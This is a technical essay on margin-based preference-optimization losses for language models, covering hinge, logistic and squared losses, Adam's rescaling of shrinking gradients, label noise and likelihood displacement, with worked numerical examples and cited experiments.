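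At large margins, the tail of the loss function matters more. The exponential and Savage losses keep pushing the margin up, as the logistic loss does, while the truncated squared loss stops, as the hinge does. Tang and colleagues regard stopping or pulling the margin back as stronger regularization at the same β. They illustrate this with three responses that the labels always rank in the same order and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. At β = 1, the losses that never stop pushing drive the model to choose the top response every time. The hinge loss can reach its minimum when that response has a probability of 67%, and the squared loss reaches its minimum at 56%.

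They add that real preferences are almost never deterministic, so the losses that never stop increasing the margin are reasonably well behaved, though this is less reassuring when each pair has only one label.

In the GPO experiments, the choice of loss function made little difference once β was tuned for it. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled pairs of summaries and later judged the trained models. With all six losses, win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the peaks were similar. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for the others. At β = 10, the hinge's threshold is only 0.1 nats for a whole summary. In another test, with human labels and a language model as the judge, Tang and colleagues compared the six losses directly at β = 0.1, and every win rate was between 46% and 53%.

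### RePO's convex-envelope argument

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer RePO's hinge to a logistic loss. They prove that, on the interval from −a to b, a 0–1 loss that equals 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise has the convex envelope max(0, −x)/a. The convex envelope is the highest convex function that never exceeds the original. With x = M − γ, this envelope is RePO's loss divided by a. The 0–1 loss and its envelope both reach their minimum at every x ≥ 0. The logistic loss is not the envelope, and Wu and colleagues say this difference explains RePO's robustness to poor local minima.

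The theorem is correct, but its 0–1 loss counts a pair as an error whenever the margin is below the threshold, even if the chosen response scores higher. At γ = 0.4, for example, a pair with a margin of 0.3 is an error. The theorem also requires a finite interval, because the envelope flattens towards zero as *a* grows, but log-probabilities have no lower limit.

The argument also covers only one margin with one label. When labels conflict, minimizing the total hinge loss doesn't necessarily minimize the number of errors. Take a model with a single parameter w, a threshold of 1, three pairs with margin w and a fourth with margin −4w. At w = 1, the three pairs reach the threshold and the fourth misses it by 5, for a total hinge loss of 5. At w = −0.25, the fourth reaches the threshold and the other three each miss it by 1.25, for a total of 3.75. That is the lowest possible total, but it leaves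 three pairs misranked, compared with one at w = 1.

Another problem with the local-minima explanation is that the logistic loss is also convex in the margin, and neither loss is convex in a neural network's parameters.

*Minimizing the Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David and colleagues, 2012) gives better support for the hinge, because it allows for data that no predictor fits perfectly. It compares the error rate of the predictor that minimizes a convex loss with the margin error rate of the best predictor. The margin error rate also counts correct answers whose margin is too small. For guarantees of this kind, the hinge is essentially optimal among convex losses. The result covers classification errors by linear predictors, so it doesn't show that a language model trained with a hinge will write better answers.

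### The argument for a large target

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue for a large γ. They study ranking error, the share of pairs that a model orders against the label, under losses of the form Φ(m − γ). A misordered pair has a margin of zero or less, so its loss is at least Φ(−γ). The ranking error therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by Φ(−γ). For the logistic loss, Φ(−γ) rises from 0.69 at γ = 0 to 1.31 at γ = 1 and 5.01 at γ = 5, so a larger γ seems to tighten this bound.

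But the average loss rises with γ too. If every pair has a margin of 2, the model is guaranteed to misorder at most 18% of pairs at γ = 0, 24% at γ = 1 and 61% at γ = 5. A larger target improves the guarantee only if training widens the margins enough to compensate.

Mohri and Zhong call this limit K, the largest score difference the model can produce. When γ exceeds K, no pair can reach the target, and for the logistic loss the bound can't fall much below 1 − K/γ. They reason that K is very large in language models, so developers should set γ "as large as optimization stability permits".

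They also claim that a positive γ is necessary. Their proof uses a pair whose two responses get almost the same score from every available model. A model that scores everything equally then has nearly the lowest possible loss, but it can still count as misordering the pair. Adding a target doesn't solve this problem, because K is close to zero for that pair, so the bound is close to 100% whatever γ is. For other pairs, the bound from the average loss also holds at γ = 0.

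In practice, large target margins have lowered response quality. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with six RePO thresholds from 0 to 1 nat per token. Raising the threshold widened the average training margin, but judged quality rose and then fell. SimPO's quality followed the same pattern as γ increased, even while its ranking of held-out pairs improved. The theorem concerns the ranking of given responses, so these results don't contradict it, but they are a good reason not to choose γ by the theorem alone.

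Mohri and Zhong themselves object to using the same target for every pair, because that requires a wide margin even between responses that mean nearly the same thing. Their alternative, SA-DPO, adds to DPO a target margin that grows with the difference in meaning between the two responses. In tests on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, they split the held-out pairs by that difference.

| Pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
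|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The figures are ranking accuracies. In a separate comparison of generated answers, a ranking model preferred SA-DPO to DPO 58.5% of the time.

SA-DPO sets a larger target margin when two responses differ more in meaning, but that difference isn't a measure of how much raters agree. Two solutions to a sum may differ by one digit, so SA-DPO would give them a small target, even though everyone will prefer the correct one. It would give a large target to two poems with nothing in common, even if they split the raters evenly.

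Mohri and Zhong's test on 100 pairs of near-identical responses is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17, which they attribute to the margin it requires, but DPO has no added target margin to relax. SA-DPO reached a margin of about 6.3, compared with 1.7 for DPO, so it separated the responses in each pair more.

They also recommend losses that grow faster when a pair falls short of the margin. On a dataset of human comparisons, a cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − z)³, reached a ranking accuracy of 99.7%, compared with 71.6% for DPO. People disagree about many such comparisons, so accuracy that high probably means the model memorized labels, including those from raters in the minority.

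### Curvature and the squared loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, favour the squared loss because of its curvature. Where a loss is flat, very different margins give nearly the same loss, so you can infer little about the margin from a low loss. The squared loss has the same second derivative at every margin, while the logistic loss's second derivative falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10.

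Agarwal and colleagues' theorem bounds the KL divergence between the best policy for a loss and a trained policy whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. The bound gets tighter as the curvature increases, and looser if the dataset lacks the kinds of responses the best policy would produce. The theorem assumes that the model can reach the best margin for every pair at once. This is a stronger assumption for the squared loss, which fits preferences exactly only if p changes linearly with the difference in quality. They consider that linear relationship less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

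The theorem supports a two-sided target more than a hard cutoff. The truncated squared loss has curvature only below its threshold. The ordinary hinge consists of straight lines, so it fails the simplest version of the curvature condition. The analysis does not cover SimPO's length normalization.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the logistic and squared losses on the TL;DR summaries with a 770-million-parameter model. They trained for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs, or about ten passes over the 64,000 comparisons. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps, or one pass, and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it stayed near its peak. By the end, the average margin relative to the reference model was about 73 nats for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss. They give the curvature at those margins as 0.00066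 and 2.0. (These figures omit a factor of β². Including it gives about 0.0000066 and 0.5, which widens the gap.)

The collapse may have been smaller than the judge's scores suggest. The judge's instructions described a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", and DPO is known to lengthen summaries on this dataset. The learning rate was also three to ten times higher than in the GPO experiments. The two studies are compatible if the shape of the loss has little effect on the best checkpoint but a larger effect on how quickly quality falls afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a hinge, so their results can't be used to separate the benefit of stopping at a target margin from the benefit of pulling the margin back towards it.

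## What keeps the model changing after most pairs pass the threshold

If 90 of the 100 pairs in a batch have margins past the threshold, the hinge gradient comes only from the other ten. The model may still change almost as quickly, because common optimizers scale up small gradients. Updates from those ten pairs, or from a supervised or KL term, can also change the margins of the 90 that have passed the threshold.

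### The pairs that stay active

Easy pairs tend to cross the threshold first, which leaves the hard, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Suppose 10 of the 100 labels are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 5% to 20% as a rule of thumb for annotation noise. A model that has learned what the correct labels have in common will rank most of the mislabelled pairs against their labels. If 87 of the 90 correctly labelled pairs have passed the threshold but only 3 of the 10 mislabelled ones have, then 7 of the 10 pairs still below it are mislabelled.

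The table compares a hinge with a threshold of 1 and an ordinary logistic loss on this batch. The margins are invented.

| Pairs | Scaled margin | Hinge weight | Logistic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 correct labels, finished | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 correct labels, active | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 wrong labels, finished | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 7 wrong labels, active | −2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Net push toward the better responses | | −4 | +5.3 |

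The two losses push almost equally hard on a mislabelled pair. They differ on the 87 finished pairs, whose small logistic weights add up to more than the push from the wrong labels. The logistic loss's advantage shrinks during training. If the finished pairs had margins of 5 instead of 2, the logistic loss would also have a net push of 4.1 in the wrong direction.

The net push matters only as far as an update on one pair carries over to others. If it does, the wrong labels gradually lower the margins of the correctly labelled pairs. Once four of those pairs fall back below the threshold, each has a weight of 1 again, and seven correctly labelled pairs balance seven mislabelled ones. The correctly labelled pairs lose their surplus margin, but the model still ranks their responses in the right order. If the model instead memorizes the wrong labels one by one, the hinge loss stops pushing on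 each mislabelled pair once the wrong response leads by the threshold, while the logistic loss keeps widening the lead.

Correcting a hinge for label noise can remove its stopping point. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that labels flip at random at a known rate ε, and constructs a loss that on average equals the loss with correct labels. For a hinge with a threshold of 1 on the scaled margin z, the construction gives

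L = [(1 − ε) max(0, 1 − z) − ε max(0, 1 + z)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.1, the gradient weight is 1.25 for margins between −1 and 1, and 0.125 for every margin above 1. In the example batch, the net push toward the better responses becomes 6.4, close to the 6 that a plain hinge would give if all the labels were correct. But pairs with margins above 1 now keep changing the model for as long as training continues, because their weight stays at 0.125 however large the margin grows.

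cDPO, one of the methods reviewed in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), has the opposite effect. It replaces each hard label with a probability of 1 − ε that the label is right. At ε = 0.1, this has the same effect as a 90–10 split among raters: the logistic loss is lowest at a scaled margin of 2.2 and pulls the margin back from above, so cDPO has a two-sided target. Both corrections use one flip rate for the whole dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate depend on the pair, which seems more realistic, since people are more likely to disagree about close calls.

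There is good evidence that label noise matters in preference training, but less evidence about how a hinge loss handles it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* reports that earlier studies found alignment gets worse as the noise rate rises. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses each pair's reference-relative margin during training to estimate whether its label is correct, reversed or a tie, and adjusts the loss accordingly. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

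Some active pairs still carry useful information. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) with no flipped labels, a method that discards the worst-fitting pairs had an error of 0.722, against 0.162 for a fit that used every pair. A hinge keeps the badly fitting pairs and drops the easy ones, so the model can still learn from the hard pairs but is also fully exposed to wrong labels. Wu and colleagues report the share of pairs past the threshold for RePO, but not how many of the active pairs are mislabelled.

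### How Adam rescales a shrinking gradient

With plain gradient descent, a batch with fewer active pairs produces a smaller update. If all the pairs' gradients point the same way, going from 100 active pairs to 10 cuts the batch's average gradient to a tenth. If the gradients are independent, they partly cancel, and the average falls only to about a third, because the length of a sum of n independent vectors grows with √n.

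Adam can undo the reduction. It keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient g and another, v, of the squared gradient:

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 gₜ

vₜ = ρ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) gₜ²

The step is the learning rate times m/√v, apart from corrections for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size and stays there, √v eventually does too, and the step returns to its old size.

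The delay depends on the decay rate ρ. After the gradient drops, the old contribution to v falls to 37% of its value in about 1/(1 − ρ) steps, which is 20 for ρ = 0.95 and 1,000 for the usual default of 0.999. The step takes longer to recover. The table shows the step size as a fraction of its earlier value after the gradient suddenly falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Steps after the drop | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.999 |
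|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

These figures assume a long period of steady gradients before the drop. In a short run at ρ = 0.999, Adam's bias correction makes v close to a plain average over the run so far. If the drop came at step 200 of a 467-step run, the length of one RePO run, the step would have recovered to only 16% of its earlier size by the end. Many preference runs at this default setting therefore finish before Adam can restore the step. At ρ = 0.95, Adam would restore it within a quarter of the run.

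In practice the drop is rarely this large or sudden. In that RePO run, the share of finished pairs rose by only ten percentage points over 200 steps. If the pairs' gradients stayed the same size, that would reduce the overall gradient by between a tenth and a fifth.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observed the underlying lag directly in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*. In a small transformer trained on synthetic reasoning problems with ρ = 0.999, the size of v fell by a factor of 0.999003 per step before each sudden jump in the loss, almost exactly the decay the formula gives when the current gradient adds almost nothing. The updates grew until training became unstable, and v rose too slowly when the gradients increased again. Lowering ρ made these jumps less frequent, including in a language model with 187 million parameters. None of these models was trained on preference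 pairs.

The same lag affects how a run responds to an unusually hard batch late in training. Suppose gradients have long been small and steady, and then one batch has a gradient ten times larger. At ρ = 0.999, the next step is 1.8 times the usual size. At 0.95, v rises at once and the step is 0.8 times the usual size. A lower ρ therefore restores the step size sooner when few pairs are active, but also limits it sooner when many become active again.

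Even a batch with no active pairs moves the model, because the momentum term m still includes earlier gradients. If every later batch also had a zero gradient, the remaining momentum would add up to about nine more full steps.

### How active pairs move finished ones

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives how a small step of plain gradient descent on one batch changes the margin of any given pair. With hinge weights in place of logistic ones, the margin of pair k changes by about

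(η/B) Σᵢ aᵢ ∇mₖ · ∇mᵢ

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, and aᵢ is 1 for an active pair and 0 for a finished one. For a finished pair, the term with i = k disappears but the others remain. If the pair's gradient mostly points the same way as those of the active pairs, its margin drifts further past the threshold. If the gradients conflict, its margin shrinks, and the hinge does nothing until the pair falls below the threshold and returns at full weight.

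Small overlaps between pairs' gradients can add up. Suppose the dot product of a finished pair's margin gradient with that of each of ten active pairs is a tenth of the squared length of the finished pair's gradient. Together, the ten active pairs then move the finished pair's margin as far as its own gradient would have if it were still active.

Held-out pairs give some idea of how far updates on other pairs can move a pair's margin, because their own weight is zero throughout training. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, for up to six epochs. At β = 0.075, the average margin on held-out pairs, relative to the reference model, rose from zero to 22 nats. The median was 19 nats and the 95th percentile was 68.

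A hinge with a threshold of 10 nats would have produced smaller updates late in such a run, so we can't use the 22 nats to predict how far pairs would move after passing the threshold. But they show that pairs can move a long way without contributing any gradient, and in this case they moved mostly in the direction of the labels. A threshold therefore removes only a pair's own gradient and doesn't cap its margin.

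### Where a hinge and a regularizer balance

If every pair has passed the threshold and the loss has no other term, the gradient is zero and the model can stop changing. SLiC-HF never stops this way because its loss also has a supervised term, but the gradients of that term and the hinge can still balance.

Let R be the regularizer, such as the supervised loss or a KL divergence from the starting model, and let the total loss be the sum of all the hinge losses plus λR. At a resting point, the gradients cancel:

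λ∇R = Σᵢ aᵢ ∇mᵢ

The weight aᵢ is 1 for a pair below the threshold and 0 for a pair above it. Exactly at the threshold, the hinge's slope changes abruptly from −1 to 0, so the weight can be anything between 0 and 1. Deleting every pair above the threshold would therefore leave the balance unchanged.

A support vector machine has the same structure. Its margin is w·xᵢ and R is half the squared length of w, so the condition becomes w = (1/λ) Σᵢ aᵢ xᵢ. The examples with nonzero weights aᵢ are the support vectors.

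With one parameter w, one pair with margin w, a threshold of 1 and R = w²/2, the regularizer pulls w towards zero with a force of λw. At λ = 0.3, that force is 0.3 at the threshold, so the pair needs an average weight of 0.3 to stay there. Its weight at each step is either 0 or 1, so the margin repeatedly falls just below the threshold and a full push moves it back above. The pair is therefore active in about 30% of the steps. At λ = 1.5, the pull at the threshold is stronger than the hinge's maximum push, so the margin settles at 0.67, where the pair has a constant weight of 1.

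With a regularizer, training on a logistic loss also converges, at the point where λw = σ(−w). This point shifts differently from the hinge loss's when the regularization is weaker.

| λ | Hinge rests at | Logistic rests at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.36 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 5.25 |

With the hinge loss, the pair's margin stays at the threshold across the whole range of regularization strengths λ, while with the logistic loss it grows slowly as λ shrinks. In this setting, a threshold makes the final margin less sensitive to λ.

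In a language model, any smooth resting point must satisfy the equation, but training may never reach one because the learning rate usually falls to zero first. The derivation suggests that if a run is close to balance, many pairs should sit near the threshold and switch on and off repeatedly. A log of each pair's weight would show this.

### Where a logistic loss stops in a finite run

Even with a logistic loss, a real run ends with its margins at some finite value. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that a pair effectively stops once the slope of its loss falls below a tolerance τ, which combines the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the length of the run. For DPO the slope is βσ(−βD), where D is the reference-relative margin in nats, and setting it equal to τ gives

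D\* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the model should hardly move. Above 2τ, the stopping margin rises with β until β ≈ 4.6τ and then falls, because the loss flattens sooner at a larger β.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction on the HelpSteer3 runs, using plain gradient descent at a fixed peak learning rate. The table compares the measured margins with the model's prediction at the fitted value τ = 0.000637 and with the 1/β threshold that TRL's hinge would have at the same β.

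| β | Hinge threshold (nats) | Predicted logistic stop (nats) | Measured average margin, held-out pairs (nats) | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 400 | 429 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 269 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 13 | 63 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The measured margins have the predicted peak but are generally much lower, because the formula gives the maximum for a single pair. The formula is also wrong at β = 0.001, where it predicts no movement. Kruzhilov fitted τ to the same runs, so the agreement in shape is a consistency check rather than an independent test.

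The comparison with the hinge suggests that the logistic tail matters only at some values of β. At β = 0.0025 and 0.01, the average held-out margin ended below the hinge's threshold, so a hinge would probably have kept training on most of those pairs. At 0.075 and 0.3, the logistic loss raised the average margin well past that threshold. Kruzhilov did not train a model with a hinge loss, so this compares measured logistic margins with calculated thresholds.

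Adam largely cancels the extra factor of β in DPO's gradient at common β values from 0.01 to 0.2. The stopping margin then becomes (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), where τ is now a tolerance on the gradient weight, so it is proportional to 1/β, like the hinge's threshold. The two still differ because the developer sets the hinge's threshold directly, while the logistic loss's effective stopping point also depends on the learning rate, the noise and the length of the run.

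The loss value doesn't show how far training has moved the model. Kruzhilov trained the same Qwen model on UltraFeedback twice, first with β = 0.01 and then with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After six epochs, the DPO losses on held-out pairs were almost identical, at 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergence was 0.81 per token in the first run and 0.28 in the second. On AlpacaEval 2, with a Qwen model as judge, the length-controlled win rates were 48.6% and 62.4%. The loss depends only on the product of β and the margin D, so a wide margin with a small β can give the same loss as a narrow margin with a large β. TRL's hinge loss also depends only on this product.

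### Delaying the fade with a gate

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how quickly DPO's gradient weight falls during training. They tested four models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on two datasets. Over the first 4,500 training examples, the average weight on held-out pairs fell by 4% to 68%. DPO's weight starts at 0.5, so even the largest fall would leave it at 0.16. The average pair was therefore still far from the range where a logistic loss, like a hinge past its threshold, has almost no gradient.

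Their method, Gate-DPO, reduces the pressure on rejected responses that are already improbable. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the changes in the two log-probabilities relative to the reference model, the loss is

L = −log σ(β(r⁺ − g r⁻))

The gate g is close to 1 while the rejected response has an ordinary probability, and it falls as that probability drops. Training treats g as a constant when computing the gradient, so the rejected response is pushed down g times as strongly as the chosen response is pushed up. But g also shrinks the margin inside the logistic function, which keeps the gradient weight shared by both responses higher than it would be without the gate.

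The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability hasn't changed and the rejected response's has fallen by 40 nats. DPO's scaled margin is then 4, and both responses have a gradient weight of 0.018. With g at 0.44, the lowest value the gate can take in the token-level version, the scaled margin is about 1.75 and the common weight is 0.15. The chosen response's gradient weight is therefore about eight times what it was under DPO. Although the gate is meant to protect the rejected response, that response's weight is 0.065, more than three times its weight under DPO.

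Mouiche and Bahi describe gating's effect on the fading gradient as "a delay rather than a removal of eventual saturation". The gate never closes completely, so the margin can still grow and the gradient can still fade. Gating slowed the fade in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset they measured. For Pythia 410M on Anthropic's human preference data, the average weight fell by about 25% instead of 43.5%. The exception was LLaMA 7B on UltraFeedback, where the token-level gate increased the drop from 5.0% to 14.3%.

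On Pythia, DPO widened the margin by 14.5 nats while the chosen responses lost 11.9 nats of log-probability. With gating, the margin widened by only 8.5 to 8.9 nats, and the chosen responses gained a little over 1 nat. Weakening the push on one response shifted part of it to the other response in the pair, rather than only reducing the total amount of training.

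## How both responses can become less likely while the margin is met

In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run on Pythia, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.9 nats and that of the rejected ones by 26.4. A cutoff on the margin doesn't prevent both from falling.

### A shift that leaves the margin unchanged

Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45, for a margin of 5. Subtracting the same amount c from both gives

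(−40 − c) − (−45 − c) = 5

At c = 10, both responses are about 22,000 times less likely than before, but the margin is still 5. Any loss computed from the margin alone, whether logistic, hinge or squared, therefore keeps the same value and gradient weight. This also holds when scores are relative to a reference model, because the reference terms are constants. If scores are averaged over tokens, the equivalent shift lowers both averages by the same amount per token. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) makes the same point about DPO and adds that once the gap is wide enough, the loss gives no incentive to raise the two probabilities again.

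ξ-DPO's ratio of averages does change under such a shift. But training treats the ratio's denominator as a constant, so the gradient still pushes only on the difference.

### Why one update can lower both probabilities

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how training produces these shifts. They call the cause gradient entanglement. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. One step of gradient descent on a margin loss moves the parameters by s(g⁺ − g⁻), where s combines the learning rate, the gradient weight and any factor of β. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

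Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ s(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

Δ log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ s(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The margin therefore changes by s‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. What happens to each response depends on how large g⁺·g⁻ is.

| Size of g⁺·g⁻ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖g⁺‖² and ‖g⁻‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Above ‖g⁺‖², below ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above ‖g⁻‖², below ‖g⁺‖² | Rises | Rises less |

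The last row is a concern in safety training, where the rejected response may be harmful text. Yuan and colleagues found that the gradient for the rejected response often has a larger norm than the one for the chosen response, which makes it more common for both responses to become less likely.

If ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9, g⁺·g⁻ = 5 and s = 1, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 4 − 5 = −1 nat and that of the rejected response by 5 − 9 = −4 nats, so the margin grows by 3 nats. If the margin starts 6 nats below its threshold, reaching the threshold lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 2 nats and the rejected response's by 8.

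The gradient weight is part of s, so it multiplies both changes and cancels from their ratio. In this example, the chosen response's log-probability falls by a third of a nat for every nat the margin grows, under any loss that depends only on this margin. A cutoff limits the total fall by limiting how far the margin has to grow, but it doesn't change that rate. In the Pythia run, the rate was 0.82. If it stayed constant, a hinge with a threshold of 10 nats would lower the chosen responses' log-probability by about 8 nats. A two-sided loss reverses the step after an overshoot, so in the worked example it would raise both probabilities while narrowing the margin.

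In real training, gradients change direction, and updates on other pairs also change the probabilities of both responses. The approximation also failed in one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, where the chosen response became less likely even though the measured gradients met the condition for it to become more likely.

### Shared tokens pull the gradients together

The dot product tends to be large when the two responses share many tokens. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment". The loss raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The two contexts are similar, so both changes affect largely the same parameters.

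These pushes can be unequal, because the push on a token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. If "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen label and 0.8 after the rejected one, the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2, so the word becomes less likely in both responses. This explanation assumes that the model is more confident of the shared words after the chosen label than after the rejected one.

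Yuan and colleagues tested it by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more likely when each response was a single token, but less likely when both responses ended in the same extra words. Its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

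### How length normalization changes the condition

With the average scores of SimPO and RePO, a step follows g⁺/|y⁺| − g⁻/|y⁻|. The chosen response then becomes more likely when

g⁺·g⁻ < (|y⁻|/|y⁺|) ‖g⁺‖²

and the rejected one becomes less likely when g⁺·g⁻ < (|y⁺|/|y⁻|) ‖g⁻‖². The table applies this to the same three numbers as before, with each step scaled so that the chosen gradient has a coefficient of 1.

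| Tokens in chosen / rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 | −1 | −4 |
| 20 / 30 | +0.67 | −1 |
| 30 / 20 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

Length normalization helps if the rejected response has a larger gradient because it has more tokens. It makes the fall worse if the rejected response is shorter but has a larger gradient for another reason, such as containing improbable tokens. It has no effect on the condition when the two responses are equally long.

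When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the TL;DR summaries, the average log-probabilities of both responses fell under SimPO. They also fell under IPO, which has a finite target. The software library used in this test applied IPO to average log-probabilities.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, others gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability during successful training. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

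In their simplest experiment, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The chosen and rejected responses were each one token. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten such prompts, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
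|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No with a leading space, Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained the most. Razin and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the model's last layer. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector, and each token's logit is the dot product of that hidden vector and the token's own vector. Training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and the subtraction cancels whatever those two vectors have in common.

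In an invented two-dimensional example of this effect, the hidden vector moves by (−1, 1), which is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never".

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The margin has grown from 2.1 to 4.1 nats, so a hinge loss with a threshold of 4 would now be zero, even though the model has switched its answer to "Yes".

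These results seem to conflict with the GPT-2 test, in which a single chosen token became more likely. Yuan and colleagues support that test with a theorem for single tokens, which keeps the hidden vector fixed and trains only the token vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can't lose probability in that case, so displacement on a single one-token pair requires the hidden vector to change as well. The hidden vector can change in full training, but whether the chosen token then becomes less likely depends on the vectors involved.

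For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. They sum the hidden vectors along each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. The score has the same form as g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖², with hidden vectors in place of gradients. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in groups with low scores. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall, so shared wording alone is a poor predictor in ordinary data.

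"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows the practical risk with a safety experiment. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and was then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals. Training instead cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

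Displacement may do little harm on ordinary chat questions, which have many acceptable answers, but in mathematics few answers are correct, so nearly any shift in probability away from a correct answer is harmful.

The experiments mostly used DPO, but a finite target margin doesn't remove the mechanism. Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement with IPO, and their analysis also covers SLiC's hinge loss for pairs whose margin is below the threshold.

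### Responses the loss leaves undetermined

The loss doesn't specify where the probability goes, so the model's geometry influences it. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 study of over-optimization, argue that preference losses have many equally good solutions because a dataset contains only a tiny share of all possible responses. Their example has three responses, A, B and C, and two conflicting labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the model gives A and B 50% each or gives nearly all the probability to C, which appears in no pair, and splits the rest equally.

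The paper proves a general version, assuming that some change to the log-probabilities of responses in the data leaves every margin unchanged. It gives conflicting labels as a way to meet this condition, but shifting both log-probabilities by the same amount already meets it for any pair. Conflicting labels matter instead because the logistic loss has no minimum at a finite margin without them.

A hinge has such minima even with a single label. With a threshold of 1 on the raw log-probability margin, these two models both have a loss of zero:

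| | Chosen | Rejected | Response outside the data | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| Model 2 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.9905 | 1.03 |

A stopping point doesn't move the model from either solution to the other, so which one the model reaches depends on the path of training.

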